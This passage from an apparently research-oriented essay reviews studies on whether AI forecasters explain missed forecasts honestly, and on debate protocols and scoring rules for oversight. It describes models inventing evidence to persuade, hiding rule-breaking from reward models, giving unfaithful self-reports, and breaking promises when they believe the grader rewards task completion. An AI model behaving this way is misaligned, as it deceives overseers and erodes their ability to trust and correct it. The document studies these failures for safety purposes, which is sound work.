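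In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant's willingness to say that it doesn't know, which is closer to a chance explanation. The assistant helped people shop, and sometimes its information didn't show whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. One small model, Llama-3-8b, said it didn't know in 62.3% of these cases before it was trained for customer satisfaction and in 9.7% afterward. The share of these cases in which it claimed the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

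The model's probability estimates changed much less than its claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mostly made the model less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. An AI could similarly have a good estimate of how much chance contributed to a miss and still give the overseer an invented explanation. The parallel is imperfect because somebody could look up a missing product detail, and these customers wanted good news rather than a reason for a failure.

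Reward models can add their own bias against hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. An honest AI may be able to avoid most of this penalty by explaining a missed forecast without such a hedge, as in "The chance was 20%, and I would say 20% again."

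People tend to prefer long explanations, but Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalised long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for this preference. Such a model could score a short explanation that attributes the missed forecast to chance higher than a detailed story.

A more basic difficulty is that reward models usually have access only to what the AI writes, not to how it reached its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a model maths problems along with their solutions and told it not to use the solutions. For each problem, they kept whichever of 16 answers a reward model scored highest. Having the solution still raised accuracy by 15 points, but the model disclosed using it in only 1.7% of the answers. The reward model penalised answers that disclosed breaking the rule and couldn't detect those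 that broke it without saying so. An overseer who reads that the AI underestimated the effect of a warm sea likewise can't tell from the text whether sea temperatures had any effect on the forecast.

### Persuading a sceptic

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for changing another model's mind. One model played the prosecutor in historical London criminal trials and another played the juror. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence on record, but its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards a conviction.

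In trials with a sceptical juror, who started with a 10% belief in conviction, the prosecutor invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. It also became more persuasive. One of the models raised the juror's belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. With a neutral juror, who started at 50%, the trained prosecutor used false information in 73% of trials, compared with nearly all trials with the sceptical juror.

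This is some evidence against strictness as a remedy. An overseer who is hard to convince but can't tell invented evidence from real may push the AI to invent more. However, the juror was an AI, and human overseers might react differently.

Logical arguments and invented evidence both tended to go with larger changes in the juror's belief, and the reward didn't distinguish the honest method from the dishonest one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a similar conflict, in which telling models to use information was the most persuasive strategy but made the most persuasive models less accurate. An explanation full of facts may therefore be less reliable than it looks if the AI learned to provide facts because they persuade.

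The prosecutors sometimes said their own invented claims were true when Wei and colleagues asked them. Models from later in training accepted more of the same false claims than earlier ones did, and they made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial. If a forecaster developed the same weakness, asking whether it believed its warm-sea story would be a poor check.

### Learning what the grader prefers

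Besides a preference for stories, an AI could learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and providing it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training.

They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. For the other, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then faced a task in which they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Here is how often they broke it:

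| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed about the grader. Its honesty in the last column is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it would usually break the promise if it believed the grader wanted something else. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader instead of users or company leaders also generally rose during training.

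This matters for the honesty condition. If a developer sets the approval rates correctly and the AI explains its misses truthfully throughout training, the AI may have learned to be truthful, or it may have learned that this particular overseer checks. In the second case, it could go back to making up explanations for an overseer it expects to approve of them. That is an inference, since Højmark and colleagues tested coding tasks rather than explanations, and they caution that their results hold only for the kinds of task they tested.

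### How models explain their own answers

Even an AI with no reason to mislead might be unable to identify what led to its forecast. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and asked whether they had relied on it. To check these reports, the researchers asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if a model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, and at most once in the four repeats without it.

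Nine of the eleven models acknowledged influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of them, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. After a miss, an AI forecaster could likewise leave out the data that misled it or blame data it hardly used. The problem seems treatable, because when Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on the results of such tests, the models' accuracy rose to between 85% and 90% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

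Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, studied how models explain their mistakes. Six models read three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of these sessions.

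DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model, but its self-criticism was not a sign of good judgement. It mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. When the models had no information about where the texts came from, it was the least accurate. It matched 23% of the texts correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, and stated an average confidence of 88%.

The 4 in 603 is weak evidence that the model leans strongly towards self-blame. In many of the sessions, the model had matched every text correctly and had nothing to blame. Lee also counted explanations by searching for certain words, which can miss other ways of blaming the text, and had no category for bad luck. A model that has to explain what led to its choice will also naturally give reasons.

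The result deserves more weight because Lee chose texts in which the youngest writer's answer sounded the most mature. If mature-sounding answers usually come from older people, a sensible guess would be wrong here, and the models could fairly have said that the text was misleading. They almost never did. But a sensible guess doesn't justify 88% confidence, so DeepSeek V4 did have something to criticise itself for. Testing whether models blame themselves for bad luck would require misses known to be due to chance, such as an event that happened after a 20% forecast, where repeated runs of a saved game had confirmed that 20% was the right probability.

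Other evidence suggests that any such leaning depends on the model. In *Talent or Luck?* (2025), Raj, Banerjee and colleagues asked three models whether other people's successes and failures were due to effort, ability, difficulty or luck. The smallest model favoured difficulty and luck, while the two larger ones favoured effort and ability. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four faults that nobody had trained it to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. One of the four faults was inventing citations, which language models often do without special training, so some of those confessions may have been true.

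### Rewarding confessions

If models hide their faults because admitting them lowers their reward, developers could reward the admission. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A reward model scores the report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so confessing a fault doesn't lower that reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions without confessing only 4.4% of the time.

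If a forecaster were rewarded for admitting error, then after every chance miss it would get a higher reward for inventing a fault than for truthfully reporting none. OpenAI avoids this by rewarding accurate reports, so a model that followed its instructions should do best by saying so. In support of this, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, report that when no bad behaviour had occurred, the model mostly said so or didn't mention it, and that training it to confess changed this very little.

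The method can work even with a weak judge. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of exact lengths for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge graded its confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty was the easiest way to earn the reward, because a judge can check an admitted fault more easily than it can search an answer for every possible one.

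When a forecast misses by chance, the true report is that the AI made no error, which is hard for a judge to check. Suppose the judge accepts this report 60% of the time, but accepts an invented fault 80% of the time because the miss makes it look plausible. The AI would then earn more reward by confessing falsely, even though the judge is trying to reward honesty.

OpenAI also found that confessions failed mostly when the model was confused or hadn't detected its mistake. A forecaster that handles warm seas badly probably hasn't detected the problem. Confessions should therefore work best for faults that leave a clear record, such as inventing a source or skipping a buoy report, but they can't show whether 20% was the right figure.

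### What a false lesson costs

A false story directly harms later forecasts only if a person or the AI acts on it. A developer may change the AI's instructions because of it, or the AI may keep notes on its misses and read them before its next forecast. Suppose the warm-sea story raises the forecast chance of rain on similar days from 20% to 50%, while the true chance stays at 20%. The expected Brier score on those days worsens from 0.16 to 0.16 + (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.25.

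Several small lessons can have the same effect. Suppose each false story raises the forecast by only 10 points:

| False lessons so far | Forecast of rain | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.25 |

It rains on one such day in five, so three misses take about 15 days on average. The dry days don't correct the forecast, because nobody asks for an explanation when the likelier outcome happens. The changes stop at 50%, where neither outcome counts as a miss. If the true chance of rain were 80%, false lessons would push the forecast down to 50% in the same way. An overseer who asks for reasons only after misses and accepts a false one every time will gradually turn a good forecaster into one that forecasts 50% for everything.

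Developers can counteract this by also training the forecasts on outcomes, which pulls them back towards 20%. The AI might still tell stories that have no influence on its forecasts. The forecasts would stay accurate, but the stories would mislead anyone who used them to plan for the next storm.

No experiment seems to have measured how much approving an AI's false explanations harms its later forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from Jajal and colleagues, whose merger model made worse forecasts when its training treated past outcomes as certain, though no overseer approved explanations in that study.

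Wrongly attributing a missed forecast to chance worsens the score per forecast as much as learning a false lesson does, if the resulting errors are the same size. The total effect of either mistake depends on how many forecasts it affects. A false lesson about unusually warm seas that worsens the score by 0.09 per forecast might apply to ten days a year and add 0.9 to the year's total. If the AI instead concluded that all its 20% forecasts should be 50%, and it made 1,000 of them a year, the same error per forecast would add 90.

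## Debate between AI systems over why a forecast missed

An overseer who can't tell whether an explanation is true could ask a second AI to argue against it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through this kind of debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because only one system can win, each does better by exposing the other's mistakes.

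Suppose two debaters are arguing over where a judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters always choose their best reply, that line is evidence of how the others would have gone.

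The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to defend everything it says while its opponent needs to find only one false statement. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

### A debate about the rain

The AI gave a 20% chance of heavy rain at the concert, and it rained heavily. The judge asks two debaters whether 20% was the right figure. One argues that the forecast should have been 60%, because the sea was unusually warm and warm seas feed storms. The other argues that the miss was due to chance.

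One AI system argues that the forecast missed because the weather model handles warm seas badly. It opens with a genuine buoy reading that shows the sea was 2°C warmer than normal, so the system arguing for chance gains nothing by disputing the reading. Pointing out that only 10 of the 50 runs in the ensemble produced rain doesn't help much either, because all 50 runs came from that same weather model.

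Past cases make a better reply. Suppose the sea was just as warm on 20 earlier days when the AI forecast about a 20% chance of rain, and it rained on 5 of them. If the judge compares 20% and 60% as rival forecasts for all 20 days, that record is about 135 times as likely under 20% as under 60%. A single warm, dry day would prove little, because a 60% chance of rain also allows for dry days.

The debaters might disagree about the record itself, such as whether it rained on 12 of the 20 days, as the story's advocate says. The judge can then ask both debaters for separate totals for the first ten days and the last ten. They must disagree about at least one half, so the judge splits that half again. After at most five splits, they disagree about a single day, which the judge can look up. Irving and colleagues describe this method for counting prime numbers. It lets a judge check a frequency without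 going through the whole record.

The story's advocate can still change it, perhaps by claiming that a warm sea matters only when the wind is from the south. Suppose both conditions held on 3 of the 20 days and it rained on 2 of those. These three days favour a 60% chance of rain over a 20% chance by 4.5 to 1, and the new story sounds more expert. But if the true chance is 20%, any given three days have about a 10% chance of including at least two rainy ones. If six such conditions each pick out a separate set of three days, an advocate who tries them all has about a 48% chance of finding at least one set with two or more rainy days.

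An experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. Two programs debated which digit appeared in a handwritten image, and a third program judged the debate after seeing only six pixels they had revealed. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time when the dishonest one could leave its answer open. In the rain debate, the judge could require the story's advocate to state every condition and the 60% figure before either side opens the record.

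### Why chance is hard to prove

Debate works best when the AI made a definite mistake. If it confused inches with millimetres, for example, its critic can point to the line in the log where that happened, and the judge can check that line. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the judge has to read in such cases. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow from the ones before. For a computation with about a million simple steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 of which give the location of the alleged mistake.

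A true chance explanation has no such line to support it. The explanation is that rain follows about one time in five in these conditions and that no available information would have improved the forecast. Past cases can support the first claim. The second can win only if the opponent looks for an overlooked source and finds none, which is good evidence only if the opponent would probably have found one if it existed. If a model handles warm seas badly and neither of two debating copies detects this, both could wrongly attribute the miss to chance.

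Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They propose that judges reward debaters who admit ignorance, but only if they can show that it is justified. Otherwise debaters could plead ignorance about everything. Developers would notice if debaters did this so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice a case where a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

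They also say that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. After a missed forecast, the judge knows how the coin landed but not how it was weighted. Records show that it rained, but the judge has to estimate the 20% chance of rain from other days or from simulations.

### Checking a probability by sampling

Irving and colleagues left open how to debate a process that involves chance. A dishonest debater could describe a storm's path in which every gust is plausible but the whole sequence is very unlikely, just as each toss in a run of 30 heads is unremarkable on its own. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) found a way to handle this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. "Doubly efficient" means that the judge does very little work and the honest debater does a manageable amount, even against an opponent with unlimited computing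 power.

The first debater goes through the process step by step and states a probability for each event. The debaters then decide together whether the event happens. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep the fractional part. The event happens if the result is below the stated probability. For example, if the stated probability is 0.2 and the numbers are 0.75 and 0.40, the sum is 1.15, which becomes 0.15, so the event happens. As long as one debater chooses at random, the other can't steer the result.

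The second debater can stop at any step and dispute the stated probability. The judge then draws many fresh samples of that step and compares their average with that probability. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first debater leaves a study out of a review of research on caffeine and learning, and says there is a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in the study. If the second debater disputes this, the judge asks a number of raters, and the first debater wins if about 75% of them see the flaw.

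The judge can settle a dispute about a frequency if more samples are available. If the debaters disagree about how often the weather model produces rain, the judge can run it 1,000 more times and estimate the frequency with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. But this tests what the model predicts, and the story's advocate says the model is wrong. Nobody can draw another sample of that afternoon's weather. Resampling works much better for a saved game, because the judge can replay the events in dispute.

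The method also requires that small errors in the steps don't add up to a large error in the answer. If every stated probability is off by at most a small amount, the final probability must be off by at most *K* times that amount. In a process with many steps, *K* can be large. Suppose a storm reaches the concert only if 100 independent events all happen. If each has a 99% chance, the storm arrives 37% of the time. Lowering each chance by one point, to 98%, reduces that to 13%. The number of samples needed for a check grows with the square of *K*, and the constants in the proof make it about 20 million even when *K* is 1. The theorem therefore shows that such a debate is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of the resources it would need.

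### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also hide one false statement among many that are hard to check. For example, both debaters may know from a quick test that a huge number isn't prime. One of them claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that each range contains none. At least one of these statements is false, but finding the false one would require factoring the number, which may take far too long. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

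In a debate over why a weather forecast missed, the debater defending one explanation might divide it into ten subclaims about the sea, the wind and the storm's growth. Suppose exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which. An opponent who had to guess the false one would be wrong nine times out of ten, so the explanation would usually go unrefuted.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the opponent an estimator. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and human judgment decides at the last level. In the weather example, the estimator can say 90% for each of the ten subclaims. The prover doesn't know which is false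 either, so it gains very little by picking one.

According to the main theorem, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep a prover's reward low on average if the prover argues for something false. A prover arguing for something true can be sure of a good reward only if its argument is stable, so an honest prover can lose when even the best argument for a true claim is unstable.

An argument is stable if modest doubts about its parts leave only modest doubt about its conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρε of changing, however the errors fall together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable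 ones. So if each favourable study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, and ρ is 4. (An earlier version of the theorem contained an error because it defined stability differently. The July 2026 version corrects this.)

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) kept this condition and simplified the rules. The first debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second, Bob, can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If it isn't, he picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to it.

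Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when fewer than half do. She must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he can check one at random and find an error more than a quarter of the time. But if Alice says that 50 of the 99 support the claim, one misreported paper would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him reject such an argument as too sensitive.

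The new protocol's guarantee applies to every question, while the earlier protocol's applied only on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. If the argument has *d* levels of subclaims, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it can draw on human judgment only by asking people questions one at a time.

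### Are arguments about chaotic events stable?

Nobody seems to have studied this question. Sensitivity to initial conditions doesn't settle it, because that is a property of the weather, while stability is a property of an argument. A tiny disturbance can decide whether a storm reaches the concert, but it hardly changes how many runs out of 50 produce rain. Applying the definition to some claims from the rain debate gives these values:

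| Claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 of the 50 runs produced rain (10 did) | 10 of the 40 dry runs | 4 |
| No more than 10 of the 50 runs produced rain | 1 of the 40 dry runs | 40 |
| Ten events in a row led from the warm sea to the rain | 1 of the 10 events | 10 |
| None of 30 available data sources would have improved the forecast | 1 of the 30 sources | 30 |

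A rough claim about the runs is as stable as the drug example, but an exact claim is less stable. The debater arguing that the miss was due to chance therefore does better to claim that the probability of rain was well below 40% than to insist that it was 20%. A detailed account of how a small disturbance grew into a storm is much less stable, because every step has to be correct, whether the account is used to support the causal story or chance.

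The last row is the main difficulty when the explanation is chance. With three levels of subclaims and a ρ of 4 at each level, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 probability of catching a false claim, and about 190 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. With a ρ of 30, the minimum probability for one debate falls to 1 in 27,000, and the number of debates rises to about 81,000. If the AI has to prove that no source would have helped, it may lose even when it is right.

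The overseer could instead require the critic to prove that the AI made a specific error. The critic would then need a stable argument, which is easy to make when a single line in the log shows that the AI confused its units. But the overseer would attribute the miss to chance whenever the critic failed to find an error, so hard-to-find errors would go uncorrected.

Stability also offers no protection against a flaw that all the runs share, such as a tendency to underestimate rain over warm seas.

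### How people judge debates

The theorems assume that the judge gets the last, simplest question right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) cites early experiments in which reading debates of only one or two turns about a long text did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

Longer debates did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), whose experiments had 507 human participants in all. People chose between two statements about a little-known topic, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one statement and answered the participant's questions, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

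The improvement is less impressive than it looks. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group began below the 50% that guessing would give. A debate that only made people doubt their first answer could have brought them up to 50%. The final 57.6% seems to correspond to 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 92 people who guessed would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The combined votes are better evidence. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added almost nothing. An overseer who uses debate should therefore probably have several people vote independently.

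Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical style can sway a verdict. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects. Changes in style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. They helped both the side accusing the guilty suspect and the side accusing the innocent one.

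Greater length had the largest estimated effect of the four styles tested, at 11.1 points, but none of the four effects was statistically significant by itself. Liu and colleagues also kept only texts that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style may matter less. But a debater trained against human judges gets many chances to learn what sways them.

People also chose correctly 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier. An overseer can avoid this problem by having different judges read the two sides in different orders.

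Noticing the manipulation may help. People who correctly identified which side had used a biased style chose that side 48% of the time, against 63% for the others, but only 30% identified it. People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive. Liu and colleagues didn't tell anyone to focus on physical evidence, so this doesn't show that such an instruction would work. It does suggest a risk for the rain debate, where the warm sea is the physical evidence and the case for chance rests only on counts.

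Both studies used questions with definite answers, such as who the culprit was in a detective story or whether supersonic airliners flew. No published experiment seems to have tested how people judge a debate when the correct answer is that something happened by chance.

### AI judges

Human time is expensive, so an AI often takes the judge's place in training. Carro and colleagues found mixed results for AI judges weaker than the debaters. Without any instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

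Putting several copies of one model on a panel didn't solve the problem. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the panels used different models, but with only three judges, this could be due to chance.

Weak AI judges also accept wrong answers too readily. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), accepting a wrong answer accounted for at least 70% of the judges' mistakes in 14 of 20 test conditions. A judge with this tendency would accept too many false explanations for a missed forecast, whether they blamed sea conditions or chance.

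More turns of debate can make up for some of a judge's weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained debaters with AI judges of different strengths. A weak judge who read an answer, a criticism and a reply was nearly as accurate as a stronger judge who read only the answer and the criticism. Without a critic, the model that gave the answers learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that the judge was convinced. So a critic can help even a weak judge. But the judge in these tests could in principle have checked the answers, which is often impossible when the claim is that a forecast was unlucky.

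### True statements that steer the judge

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the overseer with a false belief. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who says it is unsafe is right and wins, but can choose evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage. Nobody asked about the cause, so the opponent has no reason to dispute that suggestion.

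Similarly, an AI could argue truthfully that the rain was bad luck but choose all its examples from days when one buoy was out of service. The judge would reach the right verdict on the forecast, but might also conclude that the organisers should buy more buoys.

Holland and colleagues proved a version of this for the protocol with random sampling. In their setup, a debater shifts every probability it states slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact that isn't part of the question. Small enough shifts hardly affect its chance of winning, but the information they convey about the hidden fact grows with the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until the judge's record contains most of what there is to learn about it.

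A partial remedy is to check many rounds together. Suppose a debater says 21% whenever the right figure is 20%. Over 100 checks, random variation in the average is about 4 points, too much for the judge to detect the 1-point error. Over 10,000 checks, it is about 0.4 points, and the error becomes detectable. This works only if the errors consistently lean in the same direction, and it requires more work from the judge. It also doesn't address the choice of examples, which is the more likely problem in a debate in ordinary language.

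### Whether competition favours the truth

The theory of debate predicts much better results from competition than the economic theory of Schwartzstein and Sunderam, in which rival persuaders end up with an explanation that makes the facts look inevitable. In the economic theory, the listener compares how well each explanation fits facts that everyone already has, whereas in a debate, one side can bring new facts and have the judge check them.

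In the rain example, if the judge considers only the day of the concert, the best-fitting explanation is that a sea this warm always brings rain. Once the advocate of chance presents the 20 earlier days, the judge can see that this explanation is false, because 15 of those days were dry.

Debate should help when the debaters can test their explanations on cases they didn't use to form them. This advantage disappears if a debater can revise its explanation after seeing each case. Suppose one debater explains the miss by claiming that warm days bring rain, while the other attributes it to chance. When the second points to a warm day that stayed dry, the first replies that the wind was wrong. After 15 such exchanges, the first debater's explanation fits the whole record, but only because the debater added a condition to answer each counterexample.

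## Reward rules that do not depend on how an explanation sounds

A debater who can keep adding conditions can always find an explanation that fits the record so far, but that explanation may not fit future days. An overseer can therefore reward the AI for results that the wording of its explanation can't change, such as the accuracy of later forecasts. Developers already train forecasters on accuracy alone. Researchers have tried parts of four other rules, but nobody seems to have used any of them to reward explanations of missed forecasts.

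### Paying only for the forecast

The simplest rule is to reward the forecast and ignore the explanation. When a question resolves, the developer computes a proper score, such as the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better, and uses it as the reward.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B this way on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. The model read summaries of articles from before a cutoff date, reasoned about them and stated a probability. It answered each question eight times, and training favoured the answers that scored above the group's average, without anyone grading the reasoning. On 965 new questions, the average Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165.

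The researchers compared five proper scoring rules, which all favour honest probabilities but penalise errors differently. The model's answers averaged about 660 tokens (word fragments) before training and between 360 and 2,700 afterwards, depending on the rule, although no rule rewarded length. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, an overseer can't assume that reasoning will stay readable or complete if those qualities aren't rewarded.

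*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model to search for its own evidence, and scored its forecasts at several dates before each event. The model's Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions. A forecaster can miss evidence or turn the evidence it has into the wrong probability. The researchers tested for these problems separately by swapping evidence between versions of the model, and found that training had improved both its searches and its use of evidence. An overseer could use the same kind of swap after a run of misses. If a stronger forecaster does well with its own evidence but badly with the AI's, the AI's searches are probably at fault. This test doesn't require an explanation from the AI.

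A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not a proper score. If the chance of rain is 20%, an AI under that rule gets the most reward on average by always predicting a dry day. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

A training method can distort even a proper score. GRPO, a common one, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the true chance of rain is 20% and the model's answers range from 18% to 22%. The Brier scores for 18% and 22% differ by 0.064 on a rainy day and by 0.016 on a dry day. The larger difference on rainy days makes up for there being four dry days for each rainy one. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the differences equal, so rainy days lose three-quarters of their weight. In effect, the odds of rain fall from 1:4 to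 1:16, and training pulls the forecast towards 6%.

Ye and colleagues found that this division made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome it rated most likely happened, so a developer who checked only the second measure would not notice the problem. They left the division out, as did Turtel and colleagues. An AI trained with the division might give an event a 6% probability when the right figure was 20%, then blame chance when the event happened.

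Rewarding only forecasts removes the incentive to invent causes, but it doesn't reward true explanations either. The AI's explanation of a miss doesn't affect its reward, so it may keep any habit of inventing causes that it picked up from human writing or other training. The rule suits an organisation that only wants a number. In the 2014–15 tournament, people scored only on accuracy made better forecasts than people scored on their reasoning, but their explanations persuaded fewer readers.

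### Stating in advance what would change the forecast

The overseer can ask for part of the explanation before anyone knows the outcome. The AI would name the facts that could change its forecast, say how each would change it, and estimate how uncertain it would still be.

On the morning of the concert, for example, the AI might name a buoy reading due at noon. It gives a 25% chance that the reading will show unusually warm water, and it puts the chance of rain at 50% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The weighted average of these is the original 20%. The expected Brier score is 0.16 without the reading and 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.13 with it. So the AI expects most of its uncertainty to remain after the reading.

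At noon, the overseer would see which forecast applied and later score it against the weather. Because the Brier score is proper, exaggerating would worsen the AI's expected score. If the AI said 90% for warm water instead of 50%, its expected score on those days would be worse by 0.4², or 0.16. Over many concerts, the scores should average about 0.13, and a much higher average would show that the AI had understated its uncertainty. If it rained despite cold water, the AI couldn't blame a warm sea, and if it blamed the wind, the overseer would know that the wind had not been on its list.

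A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecast. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could find useful cruxes for 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model read up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that should resolve within a 30-day window. The researchers measured how far the market price moved between the 24 hours before the crux resolved and the 24 hours after. Cruxes too vague to resolve scored zero.

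They measured price movements in bits, using a formula whose average equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If *p* is the probability before the news and *p*′ the probability after it, the score is

*p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)).

In the buoy example, warm water would score 0.32 bits and cold water 0.05, for an average of 0.12. The models in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) did far worse. The best scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked moments at random. The baseline is above zero because prices also move for unrelated reasons and the score can't be negative. An overseer who rewarded an AI by this measure would have to subtract the baseline, or the AI could earn reward by naming unimportant events on days when the market was likely to be busy.

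Reber and colleagues studied whether models can predict what their own forecasts will depend on, which matters more to an overseer. For each of 59 games from an American college basketball tournament, a model wrote nine forecasts from a fixed set of scouting reports, then compared every pair to find the facts on which they disagreed. The same model also read all the reports and predicted, without seeing any forecast, where the forecasts would disagree.

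The researchers pooled up to 25 predicted cruxes and 25 actual ones for each game and grouped those that meant the same thing. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds, whereas shuffling the labels at random would have given 39.2%. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over how often one team had forced turnovers in an earlier game. On 15 Metaculus questions, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% for shuffled labels. That comparison is less fair, because the forecasts used web searches and the model that predicted their cruxes was given only the question.

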